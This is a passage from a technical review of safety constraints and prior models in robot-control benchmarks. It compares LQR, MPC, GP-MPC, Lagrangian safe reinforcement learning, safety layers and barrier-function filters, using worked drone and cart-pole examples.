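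Yuan and colleagues chose systems that are hard enough to expose problems in a controller but simple enough for a reader to understand the result. The vertical drone is linear, so doubling the deviation from the hovering thrust doubles the acceleration. The planar quadrotor is nonlinear because of the sine and cosine in its equations of motion.

The cart-pole is nonlinear too, and it is non-minimum phase, meaning the cart must first move away from its target. To move the cart right, a controller must first push it left so that the pole tips right and the cart can follow. A controller that only pushes towards the target will drop the pole.

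All three systems are unstable. A vertical drone with exactly the hovering thrust keeps any small speed it has and drifts away. The cart-pole is worse, because without an applied force, a small lean from rest doubles in about a third of a second with a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole one metre long.

### From equations to a feedback rule

LQR needs a linear model, so the first step is to approximate the equations near the target. Let $F(x,u)$ be the prior model's prediction of the next state after one time step. CasADi differentiates it with respect to the state and the input and evaluates the results at the target, which gives two matrices:

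$$A = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}, \qquad B = \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}$$

For the vertical drone with a time step $\Delta t$, these are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \Delta t\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}\Delta t^2/(2m)\\ \Delta t/m\end{pmatrix}.$$

The software then looks for a matrix $P$ that describes the cost-to-go from any state. It can start with $P = Q$ and apply the following equation repeatedly until $P$ stops changing:

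$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

The controller is then a fixed rule:

$$u = u^{\text{ref}} - K(x - x^{\text{ref}}), \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

As the time step shrinks to zero, this procedure gives the thrust rule from the discussion of rewards, with one gain on height and another on speed.

The approximation is exact for the vertical drone but not for the planar one. In the linear model around hover, tilting by an angle $\theta$ causes a sideways acceleration of $g\theta$ and has no effect on height. But at a tilt of 30 degrees with the hovering thrust, the real drone accelerates downward at 1.3 m/s². Yuan and colleagues attribute the relatively large tracking errors of LQR on the planar quadrotor to this kind of error. Their suite also includes iterative LQR, which repeats the approximation along the trajectory of its previous attempt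 instead of using a single point.

### Planning with the equations

LQR also ignores the ceiling. Model predictive control can include it, because it solves an optimisation problem at every time step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; l_H(x_H) + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} l(x_i,u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = F(x_i,u_i), \quad c(x_i,u_i) \le 0$$

The plan starts from the measured state $x_0$ and has $H$ steps. The controller applies only $u_0$ and then replans from a new measurement, so it can react to a gust that the model didn't predict.

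CasADi passes the expressions and their derivatives to a separate solver, such as the open-source IPOPT, which solves the problem. For the planar quadrotor with a 20-step plan, the problem has 166 variables, made up of 21 states of six numbers each and 20 inputs of two numbers each. The equations of motion add 120 conditions. Each condition links one number in the next state to at most eight numbers in the present step, so about 95% of the conditions' matrix of derivatives is zero.

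CasADi first finds the zeros, then calculates several columns in one pass if their non-zero entries have no row in common. Andersson and colleagues give the example of a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns that takes only three passes to fill in, because its only non-zero entries lie on the diagonal or right beside it. A physics engine that returns only numbers does not give a solver this structure.

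A suite can offer a faster version of MPC that predicts with the linear model. This usually produces a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly and reliably, but the plan contains the same errors as the LQR model. Yuan and colleagues provide both versions.

### A drone with the wrong mass

Suppose that a drone weighs 0.030 kg, about as much as a small research quadrotor, but the engineer's model says 0.045 kg. She would calculate a hovering thrust of $0.045 \times 9.81 = 0.441$ newtons. The true value is 0.294. At her thrust, the drone accelerates upwards at

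$$\frac{0.441}{0.030} - 9.81 \approx 4.9 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

the same as the 1 kg drone earlier, because only the ratio of the two masses matters.

Feedback reduces the damage. A proportional-derivative controller adds a correction for the error in height and another for speed:

$$T = 0.441 - k_p\,(z - 1) - k_d\,\dot z$$

When the drone comes to rest, its speed is zero and its thrust must equal its true weight. The remaining error in height is therefore

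$$z - 1 = \frac{0.441 - 0.294}{k_p}.$$

With a gain of $k_p = 0.3$ newtons per metre, the drone settles 49 cm too high. With any gain below 0.147, its resting height is above the 2-metre ceiling. A higher gain shrinks the offset but amplifies sensor noise. At $k_p = 1.5$, the offset is 10 cm, and a 1 cm error in the height reading changes the thrust by 5% of the drone's weight.

LQR has the same form on this drone, so it has the same problem. Nearly all the harm comes from the wrong hovering thrust, because the assumed mass doesn't affect LQR's gain on height and makes its gain on speed only about 22% too large.

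MPC can fail in a more dangerous way because it uses the model to determine how late it can brake. If the drone is rising at 2 m/s, the wrong model predicts that a thrust of 0.294 newtons will stop it within 0.61 metres. At that thrust, the drone actually keeps rising at 2 m/s. MPC will cut the thrust further as it replans closer to the ceiling, and the drone can still stop if the motors are off by the time it is 0.20 metres away. How close it gets to the ceiling depends on the weights and the length of the plan.

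This is an accidental case of a more general problem. An optimiser may favour actions because they exploit an error in the model, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the constraint guarantees of MPC as relative to a particular model.

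One simple remedy is an integral term, which adds thrust in proportion to the accumulated error and so removes the steady offset whatever the mass. Another is to treat the unexplained force as an extra state and estimate it in flight, and utiasDSL provides versions of its drone models with such states built in. Both remedies work well for a constant error but less well for one that changes quickly with the drone's motion.

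### Learning the error of the model

GP-MPC estimates the error as a function of the state and the input. The method in safe-control-gym comes from Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*. They write the true system as

$$x_{k+1} = \bar f(x_k,u_k) + B_d\,\big(g(x_k,u_k) + w_k\big),$$

where $\bar f$ is the prior model, $g$ its unknown error and $w_k$ random noise. The matrix $B_d$ selects the state variables that the error affects directly. On the drone, that can be the speed alone, since nobody has to learn from data that height changes when the drone moves up.

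Each step of a recorded flight gives one example of the model's error, which is the measured next speed minus the predicted one. If the engineer applies 0.441 newtons for 0.02 seconds, her model predicts no change in speed, but the real drone gains 0.098 m/s. At 0.294 newtons, the error is 0.065 m/s.

A Gaussian process (GP) turns such examples into a prediction for any other point $z = (x,u)$, together with a measure of its uncertainty. It relies on a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that states how strongly the errors at two points should resemble each other. The prediction has mean and variance

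$$\mu(z) = k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \Sigma(z) = k(z,z) - k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_z.$$

Here $y$ lists the observed errors, $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, $k_z$ holds those between the recorded points and $z$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

Suppose the engineer has only the sample at 0.441 newtons. She chooses a squared exponential kernel, $0.1^2 \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (\Delta T/0.1)^2\big)$, where $\Delta T$ is the difference in thrust, and a noise level of 0.005 m/s. At 0.441 newtons, the GP predicts an error of 0.098 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.005. At 0.294 newtons, it predicts 0.033, half the true value, but with a standard deviation of 0.094. A second sample at 0.294 newtons would correct this prediction, and the combined model would then predict that the drone hovers at this thrust.

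The MPC controller uses the mean to predict the flight and the variance to keep a distance from the limits. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the predicted height at step $i$, the ceiling becomes

$$z_i + \beta\,\sigma_i \le 2.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and a standard deviation of 5 cm, the planned height must stay below 1.9 metres. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the actual height will stay below the ceiling about 98% of the time at that step. This margin can shrink as data come in, unlike the fixed margin of robust MPC.

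Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated car that crosses unknown terrain under a speed limit of 0.6. With $\beta = 0$, the car exceeded the limit. With $\beta = 2$, the margin reduced violations but raised the task cost. When the researchers added data from a stretch of terrain the car had not sampled, the task cost at $\beta = 2$ fell and the car stayed within the limit.

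However, the margin is reliable only if the GP estimates its uncertainty well. In the same tutorial, a badly chosen kernel produced predictions that were wrong and overconfident. Uncertainty is also hard to calculate over several steps, because the exact distribution of later states is generally intractable. Hewing and colleagues approximate it with normal distributions and accept the loss of strict guarantees.

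Some of the shortcuts matter a lot when the model's mass is wrong. Suppose the uncertainty in speed is 0.01 m/s per step. If a method treats the errors at 20 successive steps as independent, they partly cancel and the total is about 0.045 m/s. But a wrong mass causes errors in the same direction at every step, so the total could be 0.2 m/s, and the margin would be far too small. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) derives the usual formulas step by step and shows what each covariance term contributes. It also distinguishes GP-MPC with constraints from controllers that use only the GP's mean, which can improve the predictions but provide no safety margin.

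Speed is also a problem because the time to calculate one variance grows with the square of the number of samples. Hewing and colleagues replaced the full data set with a few representative points chosen near the planned trajectory. This let them race remote-controlled cars with a new command every 20 milliseconds.

A GP can learn the full dynamics without any prior equations, but the controller needs a prior model to fly before it has data, and that model leaves the GP less to learn. In Yuan and colleagues' cart-pole test, GP-MPC started with the wrong parameters, and its motion ended up close to that of an LQR controller with the right ones.

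### Keeping the prior apart from the truth

Such a test requires both a prior model, which the suite provides to the controller, and a simulation, which determines what actually happens. If the two always used the same mass, GP-MPC would have nothing to learn, and ordinary MPC would look better than it does on any real drone.

safe-control-gym expresses the prior model in CasADi and computes the motion with a physics engine. For each episode, the suite can randomize the simulated drone's mass and moment of inertia, or the cart-pole's masses and pole length. The prior must not update automatically to match these values, because each reset would then give the model-based controllers the parameters that the test is supposed to hide.

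The target input can also reveal the true mass. If a suite returns the correct hovering thrust of 0.294 newtons, dividing it by 9.81 gives the mass. If it returns 0.441 newtons instead, the controller's cost function will keep pulling the thrust towards the wrong value, even after a GP has learned the right dynamics. The cleanest solution is probably to give the controller the target input that follows from the prior, let it update that value as it learns, and use the true value only for scoring.

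The user should be able to set the error between the two models, and papers should report each parameter's value in both. Yuan and colleagues say that their prior parameters were "overestimated by 150%", which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times the true value. If a drone's mass were overestimated this way, the thrust calculated for hovering would accelerate it upward at 4.9 m/s² in the first case and 14.7 m/s² in the second.

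Being able to set the error to zero is also useful because the two models should then agree except for small numerical differences. A larger gap would point to a mistake in the equations or the simulator.

A wrong parameter is also the mildest kind of error, because the equation still has the right form. A simple drone model may leave out the time motors take to change speed, or the air resistance that grows as the drone moves faster. A suite can include such errors by simulating a detailed model and giving the controller a simpler one. utiasDSL makes this fairly easy for drones, because its detailed model can share most of its state variables with its simpler models, which are fitted to flight data.

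### Where no compact model exists

Contact with the ground is much harder to put into a formula. Suppose an engineer models the floor as a stiff spring that pushes the drone up when it is below height zero and exerts no force otherwise. CasADi can store this switch between two formulas and differentiate each one, so its derivatives are correct almost everywhere. But the derivative of the contact force is still zero a millimetre above the floor, so it gives an optimiser no information about the coming impact.

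Friction has a similar break between sticking and slipping. With several points of contact, the planner also has to decide which of them touch the ground and when. A four-legged robot has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground at each step, so a 20-step plan has $2^{80}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{24}$, though most make no physical sense. RL avoids this search at run time because it does most of its computing during training, which is a large part of its appeal for walking robots.

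A robot's size is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Andersson and colleagues report that CasADi routinely handles derivative matrices with millions of rows and columns, as long as most entries are zero. For a large robot that never touches anything, the main difficulty would be getting the parameters right and checking the model.

A robot's motion may have a compact model, but its camera images depend on the shape, texture and lighting of everything around it. A suite can still provide the equations of motion, but a control engineer would add an estimator to turn images into a state, so the comparison would partly measure the estimator. If the suite gives MPC the true state and RL only the image, the two methods are doing different tasks.

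### Differentiating the simulator instead

A suite could make its simulator differentiable instead of providing separate equations. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to the simulator's code, much as CasADi does to a formula. An RL method can then calculate how its total reward changes with each policy parameter, whereas ordinary RL has to estimate this from random trials.

The drone simulator Crazyflow also supplies its physics in CasADi form. Schuck and colleagues used it to calculate nine million gradients per second across a million parallel simulations, with each gradient covering ten simulation steps. Policies they trained with such gradients, without varying the simulated physics, tracked paths accurately on real drones.

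Crazyflow is fast partly because it specialises in flight and skips the time-consuming calculations of a general physics engine. Contact physics remains discontinuous even in a differentiable simulator, so a policy trained by differentiating through one can get the same useless zero gradient above the floor as an MPC controller.

Differentiating through long simulations of unstable systems also causes trouble. In the linear approximation of the cart-pole described above, a change in the initial angle grows without control by a factor of 1.3 over 0.2 seconds and about 200 million over five seconds. A good policy prevents this growth, but an untrained one doesn't, so it is safer to differentiate through short stretches early in training.

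A more basic concern for a benchmark is that a differentiable simulator computes its gradients from the true system's parameters. A method that uses these gradients is therefore using the exact physics, including the mass that the prior was supposed to get wrong. The suite can fix this by giving the method a second copy of the simulator with the prior's parameters. That copy can replace the handwritten formulas, but the suite still needs separate models for the prior and the true system.

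### Does this make the benchmark too easy?

An RL researcher could object that a controller with the equations has been given most of the answer. That objection is fair for the vertical drone when the model has the correct mass and there are no disturbances. LQR is optimal for the quadratic cost when no limit is reached, so an RL policy can at best match it after a lot of training. Ranking controllers on this task would mostly separate those that had the equations from those that didn't.

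An engineer with a real drone has its equations of motion and can measure its mass, so a benchmark that hides the equations tests a situation that few drone engineers are in. RL methods can also use the equations, for instance to build a safety filter. Schoellig and colleagues want benchmarks to compare how much prior knowledge each method requires, along with its performance. To allow this comparison, a suite must control how much of the model it provides, from nothing, to equations with wrong parameters, to the exact model.

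The objection still partly holds when the mass is wrong. Anyone who knows the form of the equation can find the true mass from a single accurate measurement, because $m = T/(\ddot z + g)$, or $0.441/14.7 = 0.030$ kg. An integral term removes the hovering error even without the true mass. A wrong mass on the vertical drone is therefore a good test of whether a learning method works, but it is weak evidence that the method is needed. Showing that need requires a prior that omits something a simple correction can't supply, such as a force that changes with speed and tilt.

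## Expressing safety constraints so that both communities can use them

The drone's ceiling has appeared in two forms so far: the inequality $z - 2 \le 0$, which a controller can be given before the flight, and a cost of 0 or 1, which is returned after each step. The inequality contains much more information. A shared suite has to support methods that need the inequality as well as methods that expect only a cost.

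### A formula in advance or a number afterwards

Software can evaluate a constraint function $c(x,u)$ at any state and input, including ones the drone has never reached. An MPC controller does this for every step of its plan. It can also differentiate the function to find which change in the inputs would move the plan away from the limit fastest.

Yuan and colleagues supply default constraints with each system and let users add their own in three forms. In the table, $y$ is the state, the input, or both.

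| Form | Inequality | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | $y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max}$ | thrust between 0 and 20 newtons |
| Linear | $Ay - b \le 0$ | $T + 5\dot z - 20 \le 0$, which allows less thrust the faster the drone rises |
| Quadratic | $y^\top P y - b \le 0$ | $x^2 + z^2 - 4 \le 0$, which keeps a drone within reach of a 2-metre tether |

All the constraints must hold at every step. An either-or constraint, such as "below 2 metres or outside the building", needs a single function that takes the smaller of two others. Reversing the signs in the quadratic form keeps a drone out of a region instead of inside it. Keeping it out is harder for an optimiser, because a plan that passes to the left of an obstacle cannot change gradually into one that passes to the right.

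RL suites define costs in terms of events. The table gives examples from Safety-Gymnasium, as Ji and colleagues describe it, and from *CRAX*. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a weight.

| Unsafe event | Cost at one step | Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a pillar, or touching or moving a fragile vase | a charge for the contact | Safety-Gymnasium |
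| Bending a finger joint more than 10° either way | $\mathbf 1[\text{angle} \notin [-10°, 10°]]$ | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Exceeding a speed limit $\tau$ | $w\,\mathbf 1[v > \tau]$, or optionally $w\max(0, v-\tau)$ | CRAX |
| Rising above a low ceiling | $w\max(0, h-h_{\max})/\delta$, with a scale $\delta$ | CRAX |
| Stepping into a hazard of radius $r$, at distance $d_f$ from its centre | $w\max(0, 1-d_f/r)^2$ | CRAX |

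Costs are convenient for constraints on contact. The physics engine already detects whether the robot has touched a vase, so nobody has to write a formula for the shapes of both. Such a formula would also need the vase's position, which changes when the robot knocks it and may not be part of the robot's state. A formula for a ceiling or a speed limit is hardly any extra work.

### What a conversion loses

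A suite with a constraint function can produce a cost in one line of code, either as $\mathbf 1[c > 0]$ or as the excess $\max(0, c)$. The constraint function cannot be recovered from the cost alone. A drone 1 centimetre below the ceiling and a drone 1.5 metres below it both have a cost of zero, so the cost gives a learning algorithm no information about how close the drone is to the ceiling. The excess does record how far above the ceiling the drone went, which the 0-or-1 cost does not.

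Adding costs together loses more information. The navigation tasks in *CRAX* sum the costs of all hazards, so a larger cost can come from one deep intrusion or several shallow ones. An episode total also does not show when the violations happened.

The constraint values that safe-control-gym returns at every step fall between the two encodings. They measure how far the drone is from violating a constraint, but only in its current state, so a planner still needs the formula to check future states.

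Converting one kind of safety requirement into another can also make it too strict or too loose. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and work out which ones can replace others. One conversion replaces a limit on the probability of any violation during a run with a limit on the expected number of steps in violation. As in the earlier example, a budget of 0.01 steps guarantees that at most one flight in a hundred breaks the ceiling, but it can be far too strict. A policy that breaks the ceiling in exactly one flight in a hundred, for 50 steps each time, meets the original requirement, but its expected count is 0.5 steps, which is 50 times the budget. A budget of 25 steps is too loose, because it puts no limit on the probability of a violation.

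### Two runs that change places

Suppose two drones each fly for 50 seconds, and the suite records their heights twice a second, giving 100 steps per drone. Drone A exceeds the ceiling by 1 centimetre on 20 steps. Drone B exceeds it by 50 centimetres on 2 steps.

| Score | Drone A | Drone B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | violated | violated | neither |
| Steps above the ceiling | 20 | 2 | B |
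| Summed excess | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | A |
| Budget of 25, cost of 1 per step above | 20, within budget | 2, within budget | neither |
| Budget of 25, cost of 1 per centimetre above | 20, within budget | 100, over budget | A |

Drone B is ten times better by step count and five times worse by summed excess. The budget normally applies to an average over many episodes, so the last two rows rest on the assumption that each run is typical of its policy. A budget means little unless the unit of the cost is stated. If the suite measured the excess in metres, both drones would be far below 25.

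How strict a budget is also depends on the length of the episode. Ji and colleagues use a budget of 25, as does *CRAX*. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 1 per violation, this allows violations on 2.5% of steps. In the 100-step flights above, it allows them on 25%. Reducing the budget to 2.5 for those flights would keep the limit at 2.5% of steps, and drone B would pass while drone A would fail.

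Which drone is safer depends on the reason for the limit. If the real roof is 30 centimetres above the ceiling, drone B has crashed and drone A has done no harm. If the limit marks a region with strong radio interference, the time spent there may matter more than how far the drone enters it. No single ranking suits every user, but a suite can record the value of each constraint at each step. Anyone can compute all five rows from those values, while a log of 0s and 1s gives only the step count, the first budget row and whether any violation occurred.

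### A state that satisfies the limit but is already lost

Suppose that the drone is 0.3 metres below the ceiling and rising at 3 m/s. The constraint value is −0.3, so the drone satisfies the limit. Its strongest way to brake is to turn the motors off and let gravity slow it down, which takes

$$\frac{\dot z^2}{2g} = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 0.46 \text{ metres}.$$

The drone will overshoot the ceiling by at least 16 centimetres. At 50 commands per second, the constraint value stays negative for another six steps and turns positive on the seventh. The mistake happened before these steps, when the drone still had room to brake.

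A better test adds the stopping distance to the height. The drone can still stay below the ceiling if

$$z \le 2 \quad\text{and}\quad z + \frac{\max(0,\dot z)^2}{2g} \le 2.$$

The states that pass this test form a control invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the drone in the set. In this example, turning the motors off is always such an input. At 0.3 metres below the ceiling, the set contains upward speeds up to 2.43 m/s, so the drone at 3 m/s is already outside it.

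A suite could supply this invariant set along with the constraint. Safety filters need such a set or a substitute for it, and RL researchers could use it to find the action that made a violation inevitable, instead of blaming the last action before it. The reset information that Yuan and colleagues describe includes the constraints but no invariant set.

The set depends on the model. The ceiling is an unusually easy case because mass does not affect how quickly a rising drone slows with its motors off. But a falling drone has to brake with its motors to stop above the floor. With a maximum thrust of 19.62 newtons, a 1 kg drone can slow its fall at 9.81 m/s², while a 1.5 kg drone can manage only 3.27 m/s² and needs three times the distance to stop from the same speed. As with the hovering thrust, the suite should derive the controller's set from the prior model and use the true set only for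 scoring.

The larger difficulty is computing the set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) evaluated a backup controller for a simulated vehicle with three state variables on a grid of 201 by 121 by 201 points, or about 4.9 million. The paper's quadrotor has ten state variables, so even a coarse grid with 20 points per variable would have about $10^{13}$ points.

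A backup controller makes the grid unnecessary. It only has to return the system to a small region that the designer has proved safe. A state belongs to the invariant set if a simulation of the backup controller from that state reaches this region in time without breaking a limit. A better backup controller therefore gives a larger set. For the quadrotor, a backup controller trained by RL recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Suites could supply a formula for simple systems and a backup controller for larger ones.

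### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods are the most common way to use a cost signal. They give violations a price $\lambda$ and train the policy on reward minus priced cost, while adjusting the price until the policy meets its budget. If $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

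Between policy updates, the algorithm changes the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Wachi and colleagues attribute much of the popularity of cumulative costs to how well this works with existing RL. When reward and cost have the same discount factor, an ordinary algorithm can treat $r - \lambda c$ as a new reward. It needs the cost at each step and the budget, but no formula or model.

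The multiplier $\lambda$ tends to overshoot. With $d = 25$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an average cost of 125 raises $\lambda$ by 1 at every update. If the policy then becomes cautious and its cost falls to 5, each update lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.2, so the policy stays too cautious for a while. Control engineers know this as the behaviour of an integral term. PID-Lagrangian methods apply the remedy used in control, which is to react also to the present excess and to how fast it is changing.

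Ji and colleagues found that a PID version greatly exceeded its budget less often during training than the plain method did. The evidence from *CRAX* is mixed. On its easiest level, the PID version violated the constraint less during training, and its final policies met the budget on all eight tasks. On the middle level, it met the budget on only half of the tasks, while the plain version met it on all of them.

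The cost function also affects what the policy learns. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each step above the ceiling, drone A's flight incurs $20\lambda$ and drone B's only $2\lambda$, so training favours short, high jumps. Penalising how far a drone rises above the ceiling, rather than how many steps it spends there, reverses this preference.

Lagrangian methods also provide no incentive to reduce the cost below the budget if doing so loses reward. RL researchers see an unused budget as a missed opportunity to gain reward, and CRAX describes policies that leave much of it unused as overly conservative. Control engineers would usually call the same policies safer. The two fields will interpret the same results differently unless the task states whether policies may use the full budget or should stay well below it.

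### Correcting one action at a time

A safety layer checks each action before it reaches the motors. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted to prevent violations during training as well as afterwards, and to do it without a model supplied by an engineer. They train a neural network $g(s)$ to predict how the action changes each safety measurement over one step:

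$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one, $a$ the action and $\bar c$ the measurement, which has to stay below a limit $C$. For an action $\mu(s)$ proposed by the policy, the layer solves

$$\min_a\; \tfrac12\|a - \mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C.$$

If at most one limit matters at a time, the solution is a short formula:

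$$a^\star = \mu(s) - \lambda^\star g(s), \qquad \lambda^\star = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top\mu(s) + \bar c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a 1 kg drone must not rise faster than 1 m/s. It is rising at 0.95 m/s, and the policy proposes 5 newtons more thrust than hovering requires. Over a step of 0.02 seconds, each extra newton adds 0.02 m/s, so the drone would reach 1.05 m/s. The formula gives $\lambda^\star = 125$ and reduces the extra thrust to $5 - 125 \times 0.02 = 2.5$ newtons, which brings the drone to exactly 1 m/s.

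The layer needs safety measurements from recorded steps. Dalal and colleagues collected theirs in 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. A cost of 0 or 1 would be of little use because it doesn't change as the drone approaches the limit. The method needs the constraint values that safe-control-gym provides, and Yuan and colleagues include a version of the layer with PPO.

A ceiling is much harder for this method than a speed limit. At 3 m/s, the drone rises about 6 centimetres per step, and changing the thrust from 0 to 20 newtons changes that by only 4 millimetres. Even with a perfect one-step prediction, the layer would not intervene until the drone was about 6 centimetres from the ceiling, but the drone needs 46 centimetres to stop. At 5 centimetres, the layer would compute a thrust of about −40 newtons, because the optimisation doesn't include the motors' limits.

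The learned formula also wrongly attributes the whole change in height to the action, so when the action is zero, it predicts that the height stays the same however fast the drone is rising. An engineer could correct this by adding a constant term.

Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by tightening the limits slightly in their simulated tasks, which involved moving an object inside a bounded region, and they reported no violations during training. The same method would have to lower the drone's planned ceiling by about 40 centimetres to be safe at 3 m/s. That margin would also apply at 1 m/s, when the drone can stop in only 5 centimetres, so the drone needs a margin that depends on its speed.

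### Barrier functions

A control barrier function provides such a margin. It is a function $h(x)$ that is at most zero in a control invariant set and positive outside it. Many papers use the opposite sign, which a shared suite would have to document. The filter solves

$$\min_u\; \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \le -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed input, $\dot h$ the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ a positive constant. Well inside the set, $h$ is strongly negative and may rise quickly. At the boundary, $h$ is zero and may not rise at all.

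The filter can't enforce the ceiling with the obvious choice, $h = z - 2$, because the rate of change of $h$ is the vertical speed $\dot z$, which contains no thrust term for the filter to adjust. The cart-pole example in the review by Kushwaha and Biron has the same problem. It uses $p^2 - p_{\max}^2$, where $p$ is the cart's position, and the rate of change of this function contains the cart's speed but not the force on the cart.

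The stopping distance solves this problem for the drone. While the drone is rising,

$$h = z - 2 + \frac{\dot z^2}{2g}, \qquad \dot h = \frac{\dot z\,T}{mg},$$

so the condition becomes a limit on thrust:

$$T \le \frac{\alpha\,m g}{\dot z}\left(2 - z - \frac{\dot z^2}{2g}\right)$$

Suppose a 1 kg drone is at 1.5 metres and rising at 2 m/s, and $\alpha$ is 5 per second. The bracket is 0.30 metres, which limits thrust to about 7.3 newtons. The filter reduces a proposed thrust of 12 newtons to 7.3 but leaves a proposal of 5 newtons unchanged. As the bracket approaches zero, so does the maximum permitted thrust. Turning off the motors always meets the condition inside the set, so there is always at least one permitted thrust there.

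This filter also tolerates an error in the mass. If the model uses 1.5 kg, the limit is 50% too high, which has the same effect as using $\alpha = 7.5$. The drone brakes later but still in time, apart from small errors due to the finite time step. A steady updraught is more dangerous because it reduces the deceleration with the motors off, so the drone needs more distance to stop than the formula predicts.

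The filter needs the formula for $h$ and the equations of motion. Given $h$, the rest is easy to automate, and Yuan and colleagues use CasADi to calculate $\dot h$. Finding $h$ is hard for larger systems, because its safe region has to lie within the constraints and some allowed input must always meet the condition.

Yun and colleagues use the backup controller instead of an explicit $h$. Their filter limits the current input so that the backup controller can still bring the quadrotor back. They also train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns to fly well when its inputs are limited.

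In their test, a quadrotor is commanded to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. All flights with the new filter stayed below the ceiling, compared with 59% for a Lagrangian method. A filter using a conventional barrier function was also safe every time, but its typical position error was 3.7 metres, against 0.6 metres for the new filter. The conventional filter could adjust only the thrust, because the rotation commands affect the height less directly.

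When the researchers removed the filter after training, no flight was safe. The policy had come to depend on the filter, so a benchmark should treat the two as one controller. The researchers also gave the filter the exact equations of motion, an advantage the Lagrangian method did not have. The results are strong evidence that the filter works with a correct model, but they do not show how well it works with an inaccurate one.

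### Checking a whole escape plan

A predictive safety filter searches for an escape plan at every step. It has the same structure as MPC, but its objective is to stay close to the proposed input instead of completing the task:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\; \|u_0 - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = F(x_i,u_i), \quad c(x_i,u_i) \le 0, \quad x_H \in \mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$$

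The plan must end in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$, a control invariant set that can be small. For the drone, it could contain only states at rest below the ceiling. If the model is exact, following the rest of the old plan and then hovering is always a valid new plan, so a drone that starts with a valid plan will always have one.

The end condition is essential. With its motors off, the drone that is 0.3 metres below the ceiling and rising at 3 m/s climbs 0.25 metres in the next five steps, so a five-step plan without an end condition satisfies the ceiling constraint. But the drone needs at least 16 steps to stop, and it would hit the ceiling first. If the plan must end at rest, the filter therefore correctly finds no solution. In practice, it should have intervened earlier, when a solution still existed.

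This kind of filter needs more from a suite than the other filters do, because it uses the equations of motion and the constraint formula at every planned step. But the designer needs only a small invariant set, because the plan extends it. Yuan and colleagues' group has applied such a filter to PPO, where the policy used the ordinary Gym loop and the filter used the symbolic expressions. A suite that offered only one encoding could not support this combination.

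### Learning the limit from labels

A robot in an unknown building may have neither a constraint formula nor a model. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) assume that the robot has a sensor that labels a set of nearby states as safe or unsafe. Their method learns a barrier function from these labels and a model from the robot's motion. It then plans with both and discards plans in which the expected safety margin shrinks too fast.

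A suite with a constraint function can imitate such a sensor by evaluating the function at nearby states. An ordinary cost signal labels only the robot's current state, which may be too late to avoid a violation.

The paper also bounds the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run, whereas many guarantees cover only one step. For example, in a 100-step run the barrier value might start at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, stay level or rise on average, and vary randomly with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 per step. An older bound that uses only the range of the scale limits the probability to 40%. The new bound brings it below 0.1% if the disturbances follow a normal distribution. Both figures apply to the set defined by the learned barrier function, which is the wrong set if the network has put the ceiling in the wrong place.

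### Tasks that conflict with their limits

Some of the most useful tests set tasks that a controller cannot complete within the safety constraints. Yuan and colleagues include an "impossible" task in which the reference path of a planar quadrotor leaves the permitted region, as does the loop that Yun and colleagues use. A controller cannot stay safe just by tracking the path well, so these tests show how it handles the conflict between tracking and safety. GP-MPC reached a compromise between the two, while PPO with a safety layer had difficulty balancing them.

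A task can also be too easy to test safety. On the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, including the one with a low ceiling, even PPO without any safety mechanism stayed within the budget. Those versions are useful for comparing how much reward the methods earn, but of little use for comparing their safety. Running an unconstrained baseline first is an easy way to find such tasks.

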